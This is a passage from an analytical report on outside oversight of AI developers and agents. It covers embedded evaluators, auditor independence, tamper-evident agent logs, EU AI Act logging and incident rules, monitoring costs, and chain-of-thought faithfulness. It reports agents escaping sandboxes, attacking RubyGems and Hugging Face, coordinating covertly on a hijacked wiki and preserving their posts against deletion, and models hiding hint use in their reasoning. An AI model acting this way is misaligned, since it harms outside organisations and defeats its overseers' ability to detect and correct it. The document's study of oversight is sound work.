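| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Named evaluator |
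|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined questions | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about its model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Because of these limits, thezvi rightly argues that the laboratories have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, but METR still has far more access than SB 53 requires developers to give outsiders.

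OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators when METR's staff started work at Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

### Promises a company can change

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents. Such a framework has some advantages over a statute, since a company can adopt it immediately and tell outsiders more than the law requires. But the company can revise it, and no regulator can fine the company for breaking it unless some other law applies. OpenAI made similar promises about evaluations that month. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wanted laboratories and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, and laboratories would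 protect sensitive information.

Anthropic's record tests how long such promises last. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models and promised that the company would define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not fully kept the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for the fourth level.

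In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would find it harder to do safety research on the most capable models.

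This reasoning may well be right, and a company that openly drops a promise it does not expect to keep is more honest than one that leaves it in place. But the reasoning undermines the case for relying on voluntary promises, because Anthropic was in effect describing the competitive pressure that binding rules are meant to relieve. Amodei accepts much of this. His November essay proposes legislation that includes audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

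### When developers stopped themselves

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026 without a regulator ordering them to. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

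OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

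The shelved release is the best evidence for trusting developers. OpenAI found the fault through its own tests and acted before customers had the model. A court would have needed months, and a regulator might never have heard about the fault. But the August pauses came only after agents had attacked other organisations, and OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when it was safe to resume. Embedded evaluators could at least confirm that a company had paused, which is one reason Amodei considers them essential to any agreement to slow down.

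The pauses also give little evidence of what a laboratory would do if its closest rival kept going. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work at about the same time, so neither put itself at much of a disadvantage to the other. Anthropic's February policy is about the harder case, in which a company must risk its competitive position to stop.

### What makes an auditor independent

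Embedded evaluators can make a developer's promises more credible only if the evaluators are willing to report bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a sensible standard, under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is hard to meet when the company chooses and pays the evaluator.

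Suppose a laboratory pays an evaluator $10 million a year, and the evaluator hopes to keep the contract for another four years. The evaluator has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to play it down. It gains by doing so if

p × F > q × D

where p is the extra chance that a frank report costs it the contract, F is what the contract is still worth, q is the chance that someone later discovers the omission, and D is the damage this would do to the evaluator. If p is 25 per cent and F is $40 million, frankness costs it $10 million on average. If q is 10 per cent and D is $60 million, playing down the fault costs only $6 million. An evaluator that cares only about money will therefore play it down.

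If a public body appointed the evaluator and the laboratory could not replace it, p would fall to almost zero, even if the laboratory still paid the evaluator. The power to choose and dismiss the evaluator therefore matters more than who pays.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture falls well short of this. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but Faculty, the Accenture AI unit leading the work, may depend on that business much more. Accenture also helps other businesses use AI, which gives it further reasons to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has acknowledged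 the funding problem and said that pooled or government funding would be better.

Tom's Hardware notes that METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still depends on them for access. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, shows the pressure this creates. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the investigators' third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The two groups also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. They deserve credit for admitting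 this, but investigators with a legal right of access would not have had to worry about it.

Some precautions that laboratories have discussed would make evaluators more dependent. One is to have employees watch the evaluators, which could discourage staff from speaking freely. Another is to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. This would protect trade secrets, but it would leave each evaluator relying on one company for access and make companies harder to compare. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and publish the limits on evaluators' access. In a signed letter, more than 200 researchers have also asked for protection from retaliation.

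Some experimental evidence suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. In a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied auditors who measured factories' pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. It is also much easier to recheck a chimney's pollution than to recheck a judgment that an AI model is safe.

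Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, because they work for a public authority. California's bill on AI assessors would go part of the way towards such independence by having the state decide who is qualified. But a developer that could choose among the qualified assessors might still pick the most lenient.

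## Whether logs let outsiders see what agents do

METR's six employees at Anthropic can observe directly, but most outside overseers rely on records. The most useful record is the agent log, which lists, with timestamps, what someone asked an agent to do, which tools it called, what it changed and who authorised it. A good log lets a security department, a regulator or a court reconstruct what an agent did long after it finished. Many logs lack the details needed to do this, and the logging duties in the EU AI Act do not yet apply to anyone.

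### What a useful log contains

The log usually comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes three ways to collect it. The harness can report each event as it happens, another program can copy the harness's transcript, or a proxy can record the calls between the agent, its model and its tools.

They propose a log format for software development, and TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* gives a similar list for companies in general. The table draws on both, using the wholesaler's payments agent as the example.

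| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Payments agent 7 | Which agent acted |
| Session and parent session | Session 412, started by session 409 | Whether another agent delegated the task |
| Person responsible | The finance manager | Who must answer for the action |
| Model requested and model used | The same model, but a newer version | Whether the model changed without the company noticing |
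| Input | "Pay today's invoices", and the text of each invoice | Whose instructions the agent followed |
| Time | 10.15 | The order of events |
| Data opened | Invoice 8841, the supplier list | What the agent could have leaked |
| Tool call | Create a payment of $300 to the paper supplier | What the agent tried to do |
| Policy decision | Over the daily limit, so ask a person | Whether the controls worked |
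| Approval | The deputy manager, at 10.22 | Who authorised the action |
| Result | Payment completed | What changed |

Logs need separate entries for a tool call and its result, because an agent may attempt something that fails. An attempt to pay an unknown company is a warning even if the policy engine blocks it. Tool calls also matter more than they used to. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out transactions, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the tools agents use.

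Kainan and Hershman's own format requires less than the table does. Each session log must name the harness and its version, but the agent's identity and the model are optional. Only the signed summary of the whole job must name an accountable owner. An investigator could therefore be unable to tell from a compliant log which agent or model acted.

### Borrowed accounts

If the payments agent shares the finance manager's login, its payments look like hers in the bank's record, and the company cannot tell how to respond to a questionable payment. If she made the payment, she can explain it. If the agent misread her instructions, the company needs to tighten its limits, and if an attacker hijacked the agent, the company should cut off its access at once.

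Programmers face the same problem with commits, the entries that record changes to a program. Kainan and Hershman point out that a commit includes an author's name but doesn't identify the agent session, model or tools behind the change. Companies designed their checks for human authors, whom a colleague could question later, but nobody can question an agent after its session ends.

Even when agents have separate accounts, access logs may not show an agent's part in an incident. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) describes an incident at Meta in March 2026, when an internal agent posted unsolicited advice on a staff forum and set off a chain of events that gave engineers access to systems they were not authorized to see. Srikumar and Nguyen, apparently describing the same incident, say that the agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before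 anyone caught it. A record of who opened which system would have listed only the engineers, so an investigator would have needed to connect their access to the agent's post to find the cause.

### Making a log hard to alter

After an incident, the company that ran the agent or an attacker who has broken in may want to change the log. An append-only log allows new entries but prevents anyone from editing or removing old ones. Whoever controls the computer can often bypass this restriction, so engineers also try to make logs tamper-evident, meaning that any alteration can be detected.

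The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and a good one gives a completely different code if one character changes. The logging software calculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code, so each code depends on all the earlier entries.

A toy version has three payments of $600, $300 and $250. The chain starts from 0, and each code is the remainder when (31 × the previous code + the payment) is divided by 997. Somebody later changes the second payment to $200.

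| Entry | Original payment | Original code | Altered payment | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | 600 | $600 | 600 |
| 2 | $300 | 954 | $200 | 854 |
| 3 | $250 | 911 | $250 | 802 |

The change affects the second code and every code after it. Deleting the second payment would also be detectable, because the chain would then end in 904. With the toy function, it is easy to find a different payment that gives the same code. For example, $1,297 gives the same code as $300. Nobody has a practical way to find such matches for a modern hash function like SHA-256.

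However, somebody who controls the whole log can recalculate all the codes and produce a consistent false log that ends in 802. Giving the latest code to an outsider makes this detectable. If the wholesaler sends 911 to its auditor that evening, the auditor will notice a later log that ends in 802. The auditor can also tell if the last entry is missing, even though the remaining chain, which ends in 954, is still valid. The auditor can hold the code without seeing any of the payments.

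The auditor still depends on the wholesaler's computer to write accurate entries. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research system that addresses part of this problem. Omega runs the logging software in a protected area of the hardware, out of reach of both the agent and the cloud company. Its log links each output to the agent's identity, input, context and policy. Omega assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not defend against physical attacks. AI agents have sometimes interfered with the monitoring of their own work, so keeping the log out of their reach is useful even where every employee is honest.

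Neither a hash chain nor protected hardware can guarantee that a log is complete. Kainan and Hershman make a similar point about digital signatures, which can show who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the signer left things out or recorded something false. They propose that companies refuse to release software without a record of how an agent produced it, so that a missing record would at least block the release. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing programs, and their paper does not report the system in operation.

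For payments, an older method may be more useful. The auditor can compare the log with the bank's statement, which the wholesaler did not write. A payment that appears only on the statement suggests that the log is missing an entry.

### What the AI Act says about logs

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk systems. *Article 12* (European Commission, 2024 text) requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

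Article 12 states what the log is for and mostly leaves its contents open. Its only list of minimum details applies to remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches camera footage for a suspect's face. Logs for these systems must record when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, such as a hiring agent, Article 12 does not specify any fields, so it does not expressly require the log to record the agent's identity, the model's version or the tool calls.

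The other two articles set retention periods. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Both groups must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

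Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which a document plants false information in an agent's long-term memory. The information can affect an unrelated task weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. An investigator would need logs of both the session in which the agent read the document and the session in which the harm occurred. Similarly, a supplier that learns after seven months that an agent leaked its prices may find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the logs.

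The retention duties also cover only logs under the company's control. If a hiring agent runs on its provider's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep, and the provider must keep them instead. A cloud company, or a company whose tool the agent calls, may be neither the provider nor the deployer, and then Articles 19 and 26 do not require it to keep any logs. Srikumar and Nguyen say that data on agents' actions is already scattered among organisations that do not share it.

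None of this applies yet, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore use a hiring agent that went on sale in November 2027 for years without the Act requiring a log, as long as its design didn't change significantly. Suppliers update agents often, so the reach of this exemption will depend heavily on what regulators count as a significant change.

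### Whether the Act covers what agents do

Writers on the Act differ over whether it requires companies to log agents' actions. Kaptein and colleagues think that the high-risk provisions effectively require proper orchestration of agents, which companies would find hard to show without a record of the agents' steps. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers high-risk systems generally in more detail, and treats several log fields as mandatory, including a timestamp, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags.

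The opposite view is that the Act does not require logging of agents' actions. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi come close to this view by rating the Act's coverage of agents as "minimal". Chu analyzes gaps in the Act and offers regulators a format for action logs.

Each view is right about some agents, because the answer depends on whether the agent counts as a high-risk system. Article 12 will apply to an agent that screens job applicants, and rejecting an applicant is an event relevant to monitoring the agent. The wholesaler's payments agent is not on the list of sensitive uses, so Article 12 does not apply to it, however much money it could lose. The Omnibus is consistent with this reading. It lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies that conformity assessment bodies can apply to cover. That entry would make little sense if agents could never be high-risk, but it does not make any particular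 agent high-risk.

The provider first judges whether its system is high-risk. A system intended for a sensitive use can be exempt from the high-risk rules under certain conditions if it does not pose a significant risk. The provider must document its reasons for claiming the exemption. National authorities can ask to see this documentation, but they can't assess the reasons unless they do.

Driouich and colleagues' list of mandatory log fields goes further than Article 12, even for a hiring agent. The fields are sensible, and technical standards may eventually require them. But a provider could argue today that a log without the operator's identity still serves the article's purposes.

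### Getting hold of the log

Logs can inform regulators only if regulators receive them. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to cooperate with the authorities, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office more specific powers over some AI systems. The Office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and retain any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. If the company does not answer a formal demand for information, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover.

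These powers mainly cover systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a software company builds a hiring agent on another company's model, national authorities will usually supervise the agent. None of the three articles on logging gives a person harmed by an agent access to the log, so that person would have to go through a regulator or a court.

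Companies may also struggle to find their own logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 survey in which half of the organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day.

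A regulator that relies on paperwork would miss such problems. Driouich and colleagues built a tool that finds compliance gaps in companies' answers to questionnaires, and tested it on 41 answers about nine AI systems. Its findings on log retention were always correct, because it only had to compare the stated period with six months. But it analyzes only what companies write about their logs, so it could not verify that the logs existed.

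### How many companies monitor their agents

With so little legal pressure, companies mostly decide for themselves how much to monitor. A March 2026 survey by the accounting firm EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium found that 38 per cent of organisations monitor AI traffic from end to end, meaning prompts, tool calls and outputs. Only 17 per cent monitor interactions between agents. This gap is more worrying after the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 agents exchanged messages they were not supposed to share, according to Kainan and Hershman.

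Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi quote these percentages without saying how many organisations took part or how the survey chose them, so the figures are hard to interpret. In a random sample of 100 organisations, a result of 38 per cent would be compatible with a true share of about 28 to 48 per cent. With 1,000 organisations, the range would be about 35 to 41 per cent. If the organisations volunteered, neither range would be reliable.

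Both sponsors can also expect more business if companies believe they monitor too little, since AIUC-1 is the certification standard for agents described earlier and EY sells audits and advice. This does not show that the figures are too low. The true shares could be even lower, because organisations that answer a survey about AI controls may be more careful than average.

Another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Token Security, found that organisations expressed 82 per cent confidence in their ability to govern their agents. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi say in one place that organisations actively monitor 47.1 per cent of their agents, and in another that 47.1 per cent lack active monitoring. One statement must be wrong, but either way roughly half of the agents ran without active monitoring.

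### The cost of logging and review

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every step would be impractically expensive for a bank that uses agents to sign up clients. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a bank runs 1,000 agents and each makes 500 tool calls a day, or 500,000 calls in total. Suppose also that a short log entry, recording who did what and when, takes up 4 KB, while a full entry, with the prompt, the documents the agent read and its written reasoning, takes up 200 KB.

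| | Short entries | Full entries |
|---|---|---|
| Storage needed each day | 2 GB | 100 GB |
| Storage needed for six months of logs | 0.37 TB | 18 TB |
| Monthly cost of that storage at 2 cents per GB | $7 | $370 |

A bank can easily afford either, although software that makes the logs searchable costs much more than bare storage.

Review is far more expensive. If an automatic check flags 0.1 per cent of the calls, staff receive 500 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 83 hours a day, or ten to eleven people working eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes may be too low an estimate, because Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take thousands of steps on one task, and a reviewer may have to read many of them to understand the one that caused the alert.

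Reviewers would spend most of that time on false alarms. Suppose five of the day's 500,000 calls are really harmful, and the check catches all five. The other 495 alerts are false, so a reviewer sees 99 harmless calls for every harmful one. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewing a bank's agents also takes expertise in banking, because the reviewer may have to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

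### Monitoring according to risk

Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend that companies monitor agents according to the harm they could do. An agent that summarises meetings needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loans. At the moment, they say, companies base this decision more on their engineering budgets than on risk.

Reviewing alerts only from riskier agents can save a lot of time. Suppose only 50 of the bank's 1,000 agents can move money or open customer records, and staff review alerts only from those. If alerts are spread evenly among all the agents, staff will have 25 a day to review, which will take about four hours. Riskier agents will probably cause more than their share of alerts, so the saving would be smaller.

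An agent's risk can change after the company has classified it, which is the weakness of this approach. The meeting agent becomes much riskier when it summarises a discussion of a secret merger. A low-risk agent may also pass information to a high-risk one, and few companies seem to monitor traffic between agents. The bank would need to review its classification regularly and whenever an agent gains a new tool or data source.

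Srikumar and Nguyen also point to sampling, as when network engineers record one packet in every 1,000. This works well for measuring traffic but badly for catching a two-step leak. If the bank records one call in 1,000 at random, the chance of recording both the confidential read and the later email is one in a million. Recording every call in one session out of 1,000 would raise the chance to only one in 1,000, provided both steps happen in the same session. Driouich and colleagues treat logs that contain only samples as a compliance gap. Since storage is cheap, it seems better to log nearly everything and limit how much is reviewed.

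Automatic checks can be selective too. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect outputs that break its policies, which initially added 23 per cent to the computing cost of running the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. These figures are for one developer's model outputs, and checking a long sequence of an agent's actions could cost more, but the same approach should still save money.

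Srikumar and Nguyen disagree with people who would rather restrict agents than monitor them, because restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted, while monitoring can catch the others. The bank needs both, since an agent with fewer permissions also makes fewer dangerous calls to review.

### Privacy

A full log contains whatever customers and employees typed and whatever the agent read. A shop's refund agent might record that a customer returned a product because of an illness. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi note that, according to the European Data Protection Board, even prompts that seem harmless often contain personal data. The log also puts in one place information that a company would otherwise keep in separate systems with separate permissions, which makes the log attractive to thieves.

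Tamper-evident logs appear to conflict with data protection law, which sometimes gives people a right to have their data erased, because an append-only log does not allow deletion. Engineers can avoid this by storing the customer's text outside the log and putting only its hash inside. If the company later deletes the text, the log stays intact and still shows that an entry existed. The software should add random characters to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody could hash likely sentences and see which one matches.

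Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared log format with privacy protections from the start, covering what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it. For example, a bank could protect customers while preserving the evidence by letting its reviewers see short entries and open the full text only when an alert justified it.

Employees also have privacy interests. If an agent helps an engineer and its log identifies them both, the log also records the engineer's working day in detail. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but coding assistants will not usually be classed as high-risk.

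Privacy can also limit what outsiders see. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, and Article 26 lets law enforcement authorities withhold sensitive operational data from their reports of risks and incidents. Both limits are defensible, but they may prevent an evaluator from checking how a model behaves with real customers. Bodea and colleagues want auditors to verify an agent's behaviour without seeing private data. Auditors can use a log of permissions and policy decisions to do this for simple rules, such as a spending limit, but somebody usually has to read the conversation to judge whether an agent treated a customer fairly.

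### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring this text for signs of unsafe plans. The text is attractive as evidence because it might reveal a harmful step before the agent attempts it, which a record of actions cannot do.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, though. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. An overseer who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

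Both models also mentioned the hints less often on harder questions. This is a reason to worry about newer models, because people give them harder work. A more capable model may also do more of a task without writing the steps down, which leaves a monitor less to read. But the experiment tested models from early 2025, so it cannot show whether later ones are worse. Models that write longer reasoning may be easier to monitor.

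Outsiders often see less than the developer does. Several developers have given customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original text, so a deployer's log may contain only the summary. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the record of tool calls. If the payments agent writes that it checked the supplier list, the log should show a call to that list just before the payment. If it doesn't, either the log is incomplete or the agent did not check the list.

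## Whether outsiders learn of incidents in time

A regulator cannot ask for an agent's log if it doesn't know that anything went wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed at least four outside systems that they should not have accessed. In three of the four cases, about three months or more passed before the company's role became known.

### Four cases at OpenAI

In May, agents submitted over 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public registry where programmers share Ruby code. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traced the packages to OpenAI four months later, and OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own.

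Agents also turned DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, into a message board where they swapped answers to timed research tasks. A third case involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The fourth and most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face in July.

| Case | First known activity | Who noticed first | When OpenAI knew | When authorities and the public learned of OpenAI's role | Days from first activity to disclosure |
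|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 5 May | RubyGems, by 12 May | Unclear | Public: 11 September. AI Office: no formal report by 18 September | 129 |
| DseWiki | 24 May | A moderator, on 2 June | Probably 21 June | Public: 4 September. European Commission: accounts conflict | 103 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September | 84 |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face | After Hugging Face told it | European Commission: before OpenAI's public statement. Public: 21 July | 12 |

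*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) is the source for most of the DseWiki and Hugging Face dates. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, which would shorten the last delay to about ten days. The Medicare case is the least well documented. The complaint mentions foreign health databases and may be referring to this case, but its introduction names no countries.

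*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly on 16 July and OpenAI followed five days later. The public learned of the RubyGems and DseWiki cases from independent researchers. The shortest delay in the table was in the case where the victim was a well-known AI company that investigated and published quickly.

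### Victims who could not identify the attacker

RubyGems noticed the attack almost at once, and a member of its security team announced a "major malicious attack" on 12 May (Willison 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). But RubyGems could not tell who was behind it. Security companies named it the GemStuffer campaign and were puzzled why the attackers had gone to great trouble to collect public pages from British council websites. In September, RubyGems said it still could not determine whether AI agents had created the packages used in the attack (The Standard, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*).

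The DseWiki moderator had even less information and, as a volunteer tidying an old website, no particular reason to suspect an AI laboratory. According to Willison, the moderator noticed the first edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. On 19 June, an agent noticed that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer.

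OpenAI had the records that could have connected these events to its agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* quotes the researchers as understanding, from people in the RubyGems community, that OpenAI never told them it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the attack in its logs, even after the Hugging Face incident, or found it and kept quiet, and he considers both bad. OpenAI may also not have searched that far back, since it described its review of agents' activity as still under way.

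It is plausible that OpenAI did not know about the RubyGems incident, given how it handled other warnings. Von Arx and colleagues' timeline includes a security alert on 27 June about unusual network activity. OpenAI's staff traced the activity to evaluations and decided not to stop the run. Less than two weeks later, agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it.

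On 12 May, OpenAI's agents tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw that nobody had reported. RubyGems published its security advisory on the flaw on 22 July, 71 days later, after somebody else had found it. Its investigation found no evidence that the agents' attempts had succeeded. Still, if OpenAI had read its agents' records in May and told RubyGems what they contained, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw about two months earlier.

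### What outside researchers found on DseWiki

Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, worked out what had happened on DseWiki from its public edit history. Infobae reports that they counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. A later version of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* gives totals of about 18,000 posts and over 3,700 names across several sites. The researchers counted names that the agents gave themselves, so there could be fewer agents if some used more than one name, or more if several shared one.

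Many of the names contained "OpenAI" or "OAI", but that alone is weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because anyone can type a company's name. The network records are stronger evidence. Of roughly 17,000 DseWiki edits that seemed to come from agents, 98.5 per cent came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses heavily. OpenAI's page-fetching tool also usually requested the same pages within minutes. Willison notes that OpenAI has since confirmed the agents were its own.

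The evidence that OpenAI knew about the message board in June is circumstantial but fairly strong. Visits to the wiki from 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI began on 21 June, and the visitors browsed as people do. The edits stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI's employees had found the board and intervened. If so, the company knew about the board 75 days before the public did.

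The public traces showed the researchers what the agents wrote to each other, but not their internal reasoning or whether the task was part of training or a test. DseWiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, so some shorter messages are permanently lost. Kitts and colleagues faced similar limits at RubyGems, where they had the uploaded packages but no record of why the agents chose that route.

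People with access inside the company can learn much more. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI. But investigators with such access may learn only about the incident they came to study. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and its investigation did not cover checking that report's claims (METR, 2026). According to Von Arx and colleagues, neither OpenAI's final report nor METR's, both published on 26 August, explicitly mentions the wiki, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for two months.

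The DseWiki report prompted volunteers to search more widely, and they began finding other sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, first discovered that agents had probably uploaded files to RubyGems. Fortune (2026) reports that others found nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

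These finds probably give a skewed picture of where agents go, because a public wiki with a permanent edit history is about the easiest place to catch them. An agent that entered a private company's server would leave traces only in that company's logs, and the company might take it for an ordinary intruder.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts to examine what outsiders can detect from public information. It concludes that such information can reveal anomalies but cannot, on its own, detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing records belong to developers and cloud companies. The experts considered an agent's timing a poor clue because it is easy to imitate. They had more faith in a mismatch between sophisticated methods and a trivial goal. The paper came out on 23 June, before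 anyone had publicly linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. That attack closely fits the description, since the agents used an unknown software flaw and thousands of packages while collecting council web pages.

Public databases of AI incidents help people find such patterns, but many depend on news reports. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated summary, places the DseWiki case in spring 2024, two years too early. An analyst who used that date to count incidents by year would get the trend wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* is more useful because it links to the researchers' evidence and notes that OpenAI disputes the word "hacking".

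### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that these evaluations dated back to April, so the earliest breach may have stayed private for three months or more. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported escapes caused by a testing partner's misconfiguration.

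Anthropic's July announcement compares well with OpenAI's handling of RubyGems and DseWiki, because Anthropic published the breaches itself. Publishing them does not show that Anthropic's agents cause fewer incidents or that the company finds more of them. A laboratory that searches its logs thoroughly will have more to disclose than one that doesn't, so ranking laboratories by disclosed incidents could penalise the most careful one.

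### What the AI Act requires developers to report

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report relevant information to the AI Office "without undue delay". The report must also cover possible corrective measures. Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

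- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
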